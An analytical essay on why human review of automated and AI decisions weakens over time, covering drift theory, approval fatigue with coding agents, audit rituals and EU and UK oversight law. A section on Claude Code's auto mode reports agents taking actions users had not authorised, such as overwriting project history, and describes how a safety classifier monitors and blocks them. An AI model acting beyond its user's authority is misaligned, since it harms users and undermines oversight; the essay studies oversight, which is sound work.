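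Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable had each made decisions that saved money or time in their own part of the operation. None of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concluded that if one mistake had not set off such an accident, another probably would have later.

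### Practical drift and everyday trade-offs

In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explained the accident partly by practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes the process in four stages:

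1. Designers write procedures for the worst case, with many steps that depend on other teams.
2. Staff follow the procedures and find that most days don't call for all the steps.
3. Each team adapts the procedures to its own work. This is stable, because on ordinary days the adapted version works better.
4. An unusual event makes the teams depend on one another again. Each assumes that the others are following the written procedure, and the safeguards fail.

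In Iraq, the helicopter crews routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighter jets. After an accident, organisations tend to write stricter procedures, which fit daily work less well, so people start to depart from them again.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argued in a 2009 book that people balance speed against care in every task, which he called the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. They use informal rules such as "it looks fine" or "somebody will check it later", and those rules are also why most work gets done on time. On this view, a reviewer who misses a serious error may have worked this way since the first day, rather than drifting into it.

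People who supervise coding agents take shortcuts of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save a lot of reading, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

| | What changes | Main cause | What an auditor might find |
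|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | The official standard | Earlier exceptions that did no harm | Staff follow every rule, but the rules are looser than they were |
| Rasmussen | The distance from an accident | Pressure to save money and effort | Several weak defences, each with its own local reason |
| Snook | Daily practice, while the written procedure stays the same | Procedures that don't fit ordinary work | A gap between the procedure and the work |
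| Hollnagel | Possibly nothing | Limited time in each task | Shortcuts that staff have always used |

An employer can use a compliance audit to detect the drift that Snook described, but the audit may miss a change in the standard itself, which shows up only if somebody compares today's reviews with the original requirements. If Hollnagel's account fits best, oversight was weak from the start, so there is no earlier period of careful review to return to.

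### Why the feedback comes too late

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 items a day and one item in 1,000 contains a serious error. The reviewer used to spend four minutes on each item and now spends one, which lowers the share of serious errors caught from 80% to 20%. Suppose also that one missed error in 50 causes harm that somebody notices and traces back to the review.

| | Four-minute check | One-minute check |
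|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time per day | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Average time between missed errors | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| Average time between visible harms | 2,500 days | 625 days |
| Chance of a year (250 working days) with no visible harm | about 90% | about 67% |

A reviewer who starts checking less carefully saves five hours on the first day. The first visible harm comes after two and a half working years on average, by which time the reviewer may have changed jobs. Two in three reviewers who make this change will see no harm in the first year, and may reasonably feel that they were right to make it.

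A clean year is very weak evidence of careful checking, though, because it is only about 1.35 times as likely with careful checking as with quick checking. The ratio reaches 20 to 1 only after roughly ten clean years. A large employer could learn much faster. With 100 such reviewers, it should expect about four visible harms in 100 days if they check carefully and 16 if they check quickly. To notice the difference, somebody has to collect the cases in one place and know that they all passed a review. At NASA and in the ferry company, such information was scattered or came to seem less serious as it was passed up the hierarchy.

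The quick check may still be the right choice. It lets through one extra error about every 17 days and saves about 83 hours in that time, worth £3,750 at £45 an hour. If the average missed error costs less than that, including the cost to patients and customers, the reviewer has arrived at a sensible policy without deliberately choosing it. But the daily time savings would also have led the reviewer to shorten the check too much, since cutting it from one minute to ten seconds saves time immediately too.

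### Approval prompts: fatigue or strategy?

When an engineer approves a coding agent's command, work resumes at once, and the command is nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced an automated replacement for most approval prompts in March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of prompts and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%. The models, the users and their permission settings were also changing, so the rise doesn't prove that users had become more tired.

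Fatigue could also explain why experienced users in Anthropic's February study turned the prompts off about twice as often as new users. On this reading, the rise in interruptions, from about 5% of turns to 9%, is too small to make up for the missing prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Growing trust in the agent would also fit these findings.

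Anthropic sees a better strategy in users who stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when needed. A new user who still gets approval prompts can stop the agent by refusing, so rarely needs to interrupt it. Someone who has turned the prompts off has to watch and step in, and the higher interruption rate among these users suggests that at least some do. Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. That impracticality is a good reason to change the method of oversight, but people were still less often involved in the work that is probably hardest to check.

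In the comparison between new and experienced users, the experienced group may have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

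Better data could separate the two explanations:

- **Errors caught.** A researcher could assign experienced users at random to approve each action or to monitor the agent, then simulate a dangerous action and count how many people stop it in time. If monitoring is the better strategy, they should catch at least as many that way.
- **Response times.** Tired users would approve everything faster as a session went on, and slow down again after a break. Strategic users would approve routine commands quickly but still pause over a deletion.
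- **Choice of task.** Strategic users would turn the prompts off mainly for work that is easy to undo.
- **The same people over time.** Following individuals from their first session would show whether they changed or whether a different sort of person stayed.

The existing evidence suggests that reduced scrutiny is partly strategy and partly fatigue. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its single commands, so they do scrutinise some decisions. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, as fatigue would predict. Anthropic also reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A broad rule is hard to describe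 as strategy, because it still applies when the user moves to riskier work. It resembles the precedents at NASA, where accepting a risk once made it easier to accept the next time.

### What auto mode replaced

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

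The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. This is good evidence that less human review can be sensible, because a company that replaced human approval of commands with the classifier would be far better protected.

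But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and real cases are often less obvious. The version of the classifier that Anthropic tested in March missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so an attentive user should catch such errors more reliably than a classifier. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a regression for anyone who carefully approves every action.

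Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

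Rasmussen's argument raises the question of whether people watch their agents less closely once they know a classifier is monitoring them too. The experiment couldn't test this because it compared the classifier with people answering prompts. If users do relax, some of the benefit will be lost, especially in cases that depend on knowing what the user meant.

### Can anyone test for drift before an accident?

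Nearly all the classic evidence for drift comes from accidents. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that researchers had learned everything they knew about practical drift after something had gone wrong. Drift is easy to find in hindsight, because an investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can search the files for every decision that led to the failure. Nobody investigates the organisations that relaxed a rule in the same way and came to no harm, and some of those had probably just dropped a useless step. Long, a critic of the idea who writes about workplace safety, objects that people call uneventful work a success until something goes wrong, and then call the same work drift.

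This objection applies less to Vaughan's research than to most, because she reconstructed nine years of decisions from documents written before the accident. Her research still began with an accident, though, and several theories can fit the same accident. For example, *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, uses a different model from Snook's and attributes the Iraq shootdown to inadequate control at each level of the organisation.

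Predicting drift is harder still. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, write that risk gradually increases before an accident and that people essentially don't recognise it. If they can't recognise it, an outside researcher will struggle to measure it. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, argues that the usual models are bad at predicting drift because they look for parts or people that failed. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which pressure to improve performance pushed an organisation towards the safety boundary, much as Rasmussen had described. Because the simulation used Rasmussen's own assumptions, it shows that his theory is coherent but not how often real organisations behave that way.

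To test this properly, researchers would need to choose their measures in advance and follow many teams from the start, whether or not the teams had accidents. This was very difficult in shuttle engineering because flights were rare. It should be much easier with AI because review software can record every approval and how long it took. If the time per item fell but detection rates stayed level for years in most teams, that would be strong evidence against the claim that scrutiny normally thins.

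### Workplaces that resist drift

Some organisations seem to stay careful for decades. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These organisations did dangerous, fast and complicated work with far fewer disasters than accident theories seemed to predict. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew general principles from this research on high-reliability organisations.

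The organisations shared several conditions:

- Leaders and the public regarded a major failure as intolerable, so safety could compete with output for money and time.
- Several people watched the same operation and could speak up about it.
- Staff trained constantly, including for rare emergencies.
- In a crisis, decisions moved to the person who knew most, whatever their rank.
- People looked for small failures, treated them as warnings about the whole system, and earned credit for reporting their own.

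Weick and Sutcliffe tell of a sailor on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere while they searched, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation. In a company with a throughput target, a report that disrupted the whole operation would probably have counted against the person who made it.

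This research is good evidence that drift isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about what prevents it. The Berkeley group deliberately chose organisations with strong records, and less reliable ones might have had many of the same features. The political scientist Scott Sagan later studied the US nuclear weapons command, which seemed to be another success, and found a series of near-accidents. NASA also had backup seals, several layers of review and a formal process for raising objections, but still accepted more and more O-ring damage.

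Most of the reviewers described so far work without these conditions. naviHealth's case managers had a target for agreeing with the algorithm, and Debby Day got into trouble at Cigna for finding other people's mistakes. An insurer could reward reports of mistakes fairly cheaply, but spare staff and constant training cost a lot more. Reviewers would still lack the quick feedback that a carrier's crew gets from every landing. A patient who wrongly goes without a scan may not find out for months that they needed it, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

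## Why organisations keep reviews that no longer check much

A review can be worth keeping even if it catches very few errors. By ProPublica's figures, Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Cigna could have saved even that time by sending the denials out unsigned. One obvious reason to keep the signatures is that many states require a medical review.

### Procedures for an outside audience

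In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. "No Smoking" signs protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. If a plan fails, managers can point to an economic forecast that nobody read as proof that they were prudent.

The expected procedures often get in the way of the work. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means separating their official procedures from what staff do each day. Suppose an insurer's policy requires a reviewer to examine every AI recommendation. The compliance department shows this policy to regulators, while the operations department gives each reviewer 200 cases a day. Both departments can do their jobs well as long as nobody compares the policy with the workload.

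An organisation can keep a review that no longer checks much without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence", in which people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and treat close inspection as a sign of distrust. They expected practice to differ from official policy ("decoupling") mainly where results are hard to judge. An education, for example, is much harder for customers to inspect than a car. If they are right, reviews of software, which automated tests can partly check, should stay closer to official policy than reviews of insurance claims.

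The procedure also becomes more firmly established as more organisations conform, according to *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research. This strengthens the expectation that others will conform too. An insurer that openly replaced its doctors' signatures with a well-tested algorithm might therefore look less responsible than a competitor whose doctors sign without reading.

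### Audits, courts and the appearance of control

Outside inspectors often miss the gap between policy and practice, for reasons Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society*. From the early 1980s, auditing spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power traced to political demands for accountability. Inspecting so much work directly would have been expensive, so auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own controls, such as whether a procedure existed and whether staff had recorded following it. Power called these audits "rituals of verification". They reassure outsiders, but can do so without establishing whether the work is any good.

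An AI approval log suits this kind of audit well. Suppose an auditor selects 50 decisions by a reviewer who catches only 18% of the AI's errors. If the auditor checks only for a name, a timestamp and a recorded approval, all 50 will pass. Power also described the opposite problem, colonisation, in which staff reshape their work around what auditors measure. For example, a reviewer who has to write a reason for every decision may have less time to read the files.

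Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society* that Power's ideas have been extraordinarily successful for academic work on auditing. Their popularity doesn't show how many audits check very little. An auditor who reopened the 50 files could still learn a good deal about the reviewer.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts respond to such procedures. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers promoted as protection against lawsuits. Edelman and her colleagues analysed federal court opinions from the mid-1960s to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to define what the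 law required of them.

Something similar could happen with AI. If a law requires "human oversight" without defining it closely, and most companies respond by naming a reviewer and keeping a log, courts may come to accept that as sufficient. This prediction is based on employment law, and regulators could prevent that outcome by asking for detection rates. Some grievance procedures do help employees, so a judge who gives them some weight is not necessarily wrong.

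### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) applied a similar suspicion to AI in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. The argument has three premises:

1. People cannot perform the oversight that these policies assign to them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and give agencies a false sense of security.
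3. They also let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability, because the blame moves to front-line staff.

Green concludes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should be the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

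**Can people do the job?** Research on automation bias supports the first premise, as does Anthropic's later test of permission prompts. But people sometimes improve on a machine's decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

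If the two groups of cases were alike, those reviewers did well. Out of 1,000 findings, 930 would have been false and 70 true. To cut the false share to 44% while keeping all 70 true findings, reviewers would have had to remove about 875 of the false ones, or 94%. The groups probably weren't alike, so the real share they caught could have been much lower. A 44% error rate is also still terrible for accusations of fraud.

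Later experiments had mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. One example, which KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows and Dialogues* also cites, was spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People were better than the AI at identifying birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%.

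These results make sense if a reviewer can do harm as well as good. Using the same symbols as before, with *e* for the system's error rate, *d* for the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* for the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject, a review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

This assumes that the reviewer replaces each caught error with the right answer, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the hotel reviews, *e* was 27%, so a person had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for review to help. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. Far more of MIDAS's findings were wrong than right, so even rejecting half of all findings at random would have reduced the number of mistakes. A review step that helped with an early system can therefore make the results of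 a much better one worse, unless missed errors do far more harm than wrongful rejections.

In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that officials defer to algorithms in particular, but it doesn't show that people were good at spotting bad advice from either source.

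The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it holds in many jobs. The reason matters too, because more staff would ease a tight schedule but wouldn't help reviewers who can't judge the cases. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that the people who oversee Google's Gmail spam protection have a tight schedule and many cases, and may also be bad at the decisions.

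Adding a human reviewer might make an AI-assisted decision look more legitimate, whether or not the reviewer improves it. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The effect may be modest, because the study also found that the origin of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision. Human discretion has also reassured courts. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, describing it as "merely one tool" that a court could partly disregard.

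It is harder to establish whether oversight policies cause agencies to adopt bad systems. Michigan ran MIDAS without any human involvement in many cases, so the state evidently felt secure without a reviewer. Poland's government scrapped its profiling of unemployed people even though clerks could override it. But when a class action forced Michigan to change, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. That remedy alone offered less protection than it seemed to, because 44% of the findings with human review had also been wrong.

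In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members unknowingly transfer steering control. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or installed the system faced any known consequences. Elish called this pattern, in which the blame falls on the human operator instead of the people behind the system, a moral crumple zone.

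But thorough investigations seem to move blame back up the hierarchy. Pilots were first blamed for two Boeing 737 Max crashes, but investigators then found a design flaw in the plane's automated flight controls, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, which reported in 2023, mainly criticised ministers and senior officials. Most errors by a government algorithm are too small to lead to a thorough investigation, so front-line staff may be blamed for those more often, but these cases can't show how often.

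Green's conclusion can hold even if the first premise is not true everywhere. If people can oversee some systems and not others, an agency has a good reason to find out which kind it has before relying on its reviewers. A more serious problem is that the justification could become a formality too. An agency might test its reviewers at 60 cases a day, publish good results and later raise the workload to 200. Approval would need to cover the workload as well as the algorithm, and it would need to expire. The public review should also compare the algorithm with officials working without it, since they make mistakes too.

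### Nine reasons to have a human in the loop

So far, a successful review has meant one that catches errors. Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons, but rarely say which. They give nine roles as examples, and these often overlap. The last column below gives an assessment of whether a reviewer who catches few errors could still fill each role.

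| Role | What the person is there to do | Could it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a decision to an unusual case, or counter bias | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Yes, if they notice the breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes, if they understand how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a set of data | Sometimes, for example if they listen to the person |
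| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Fairly only if they had the power, information, judgement and time to decide |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, if the review takes time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people to use the system or understand its results | Yes |

A rule that a person must approve each trade in a high-frequency market would slow trading even if the person never refused one. Slowing trading is the purpose of this review, so an override rate of zero would not make it useless. A reviewer's role also determines what they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, but someone who explains a decision may only need to understand it.

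Job protection is an open aim of some recent American legislation. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that unions and labour advocates see human-in-the-loop provisions as vital protection against job losses. It cites a new Washington State law requiring a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. This requirement could protect patients, doctors' jobs, or both. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often defend their jobs by arguing that they catch errors. If errors are the real concern, a better algorithm might address them more effectively.

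If ProPublica's timing is right, Cigna's reviews would have done little to provide work or slow the process. Two months of them would have filled about a third of one full-time job. They best fit the role of a stand-in. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve as stand-ins, but don't estimate how many.

Accepting so many purposes is risky because an employer can nearly always find one that a failed review serves. A patient who reads that a doctor reviewed the decision will assume the doctor looked for mistakes. The employer should therefore have to state the review's purpose in advance, including to the people who rely on it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators reward a well-defended statement with lighter scrutiny and penalise a refusal to give one. They doubt any company would willingly admit that its reviewer is there to absorb liability.

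### Testing for fictional oversight

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer with 200 cases a day lacks that capacity. Uber's safety driver had it, since she could have watched the road, so a review can fail without being fictional. Fictional oversight also differs from thinning, because it may never have been effective.

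Kasneci and Kasneci would test reviewing power by asking whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. Protection matters because a reviewer who expects punishment for raising problems may have authority only on paper. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and fixed failure thresholds at which the organisation stops or reverses a deployment. They would also measure review times, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override the AI or refer a case to someone senior.

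An average review time of two minutes could come from someone who spends two minutes on every case, or from someone who spends 18 minutes on one case in ten and about 13 seconds on each of the others. The second reviewer may be choosing the risky cases sensibly, or may just be running out of time. Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch measures results more directly, but a low score doesn't show why they missed the rest. An employer could investigate by giving a random group of reviewers more time for the same cases. If they caught many more errors than the other reviewers, time was the main obstacle. If they didn't, the problem might be expertise, evidence or motivation.

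Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative and acknowledge that researchers have not validated them across different settings. An organisation could also run the tests in a way that doesn't reflect everyday reviewing. If reviewers learn to recognise planted errors, or if managers test only on quiet days, a good score would be as falsely reassuring as a complete approval log.

### Pretence or neglect?

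Some organisations may keep an ineffective review to deceive regulators or customers. In others, separate departments make reasonable decisions that together leave the reviewer too little time, and nobody notices. The review looks the same from outside in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out what managers knew and what they did about it.

Internal documents are the best evidence of whether a weak review reflects pretence or neglect. If a memo estimates that a proper check takes seven minutes and the staffing plan that follows allows one minute, somebody knew that reviewers had too little time. If the same people then told a regulator that reviewers examined every case, they were pretending. But if the estimate and the plan came from departments that never spoke to each other, neglect is more likely. Managers who cancel a test after learning that reviewers catch 20% of planted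 errors probably already knew about the problem, whereas managers who respond by cutting the workload or no longer claiming that the review is thorough were probably unaware of it.

An investigator could also look at which errors reviewers miss. Tired reviewers should miss errors in both directions, unless one answer takes less effort. If an insurer's reviewers catch wrongful payments but miss wrongful denials, even though both answers take the same time, somebody may have designed the review to catch only wrongful payments.

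The evidence about Cigna is mixed by these standards. The company's 2014 plan for the nerve test made financial sense only if the reviews were much cheaper than usual, and managers had reason to know this. That doesn't prove they intended to deceive anyone, and Cigna maintains that the process is a legitimate check of billing codes. Uber's failure to watch its recordings of drivers looks more like neglect.

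Many cases probably fall between the two, with managers who suspect a problem but prefer not to measure it. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations which depend on outside approval would avoid evaluating themselves closely. Organisations that use AI review have another reason to avoid it, because a poor score on a planted-error test could become evidence in a lawsuit, while an employer that never runs the test can sincerely say that it knows of no problem.

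Research on other kinds of decoupling suggests that power and experience contribute. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Many never bought any, and this was more common where executives had more power over their boards and where influential people in the company had reason to know that an announcement might be enough. If AI review follows the same pattern, explaining the problem to managers will help where the gap between policy and practice is accidental, but where managers benefit from it, somebody outside their control will need access to the files.

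## What the law requires of supervisors and their employers

An employer's legal duties determine what regulators and judges look for when they demand its files. Two European laws matter most here. The AI Act sets rules for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people made by a computer alone, so employers often want to show that a person took part. Neither law specifies how long that person must spend on a case.

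### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider's product. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text, under which the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

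- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where national or EU law considers this rule disproportionate. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for this use, and it sets no minimum review time.

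The AI Act's duty on providers to address automation bias is fairly weak. A provider could probably meet it with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, but reviewers can know about automation bias and still have it. In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, people were helped by a break but not by being urged to pay attention, and it is the deployer who decides whether reviewers get breaks. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

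The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

Neither article mentions caseload, time per case or pay. Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures the provider specified. An employer could cite this to defend a heavy quota, though a reviewer could answer that someone with no time to open the file lacks the "necessary support". Both readings are plausible, and the Act doesn't define support.

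The provider's instructions could also set a minimum review time. Article 14 lets a provider meet part of its duty by specifying measures for the deployer to take, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If the manual for a loan-scoring system stated that a reviewer needs six minutes for each refusal, a bank that allowed only two would be in breach. But this instruction would make the product more expensive to use than a competitor's, so the provider has a commercial reason to leave it out.

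Many companies seem to be preparing to do much less than Article 26 requires. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about this duty typically point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses more time to absorb technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished. The amendments also softened a separate duty on training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy,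 but they must take measures to support its development.

As of December 2026, an employer can't yet breach Article 26 by overloading its reviewers, and no court has had to decide whether the "support" it requires includes time.

### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. All three require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene.

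Because of the word "solely", an employer can avoid these restrictions by involving a person. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities finalised guidelines on what kind of involvement counts. As Metikoš (2023) summarises the test in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch cases below, the involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data, and companies should not fabricate human involvement. The guidelines don't specify a time either, but someone who has to consider all the data needs long enough to read it. This requirement is a firmer basis for objecting to a 1.2-second review than anything in the AI Act.

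**SCHUFA.** The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made the exemption harder to use in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, withheld the details as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The question in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The Court worked through three conditions:

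1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. It must be based solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision, at least where it played a "determining role" in what the bank did. It reasoned that, on a narrower reading, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

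The Court relied on how often the bank's final answer followed the score, which is close to an override rate and has the same weakness. It did not examine what the bank's staff did with each file or how long they took. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged. It isn't obvious how a court applying the SCHUFA judgment should interpret that figure.

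The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is also unclear. The Court worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved. A company that runs its own algorithm and employs its own reviewer can't claim that somebody else holds the explanation, so a court might decide that the older test of meaningful involvement is enough in that case.

In a case about Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at what reviewers did. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said that a specialised team then investigated each case and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The lower court accepted this description as proof of meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

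In April 2023 the appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown that its employees' reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and saw no sign that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the same judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków talked to a driver after a fraud warning before deciding. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation.

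Requiring two reviewers to agree is, on paper, a stronger safeguard than most of the arrangements described so far, but Uber still lost because it couldn't show what the reviewers had done. The interview is a less convincing test. It shows that somebody listened to the driver, but the interviewer can still do whatever the software recommends. A company could therefore try to protect itself from a similar ruling by adding a short telephone call to every file.

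In the Ola case, drivers asked for information about the company's fraud probability score, their earnings profiles and how it allocated journeys. The court considered whether the decisions affected drivers significantly and whether Ola could refuse to explain them. WageIndicator reports that the court ordered Ola to provide enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. Under the court's reading, a company that proves its reviewer took a real part in a decision does not have to explain the algorithm under this provision, even if the algorithm was the main influence on the reviewer.

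The largest penalty in this area was for decisions that no person reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber plans to appeal. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

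A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in the process but much less reason to care how well that person checks, because no regulator has imposed a comparable fine for a review that was too superficial.

### The UK's different approach

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

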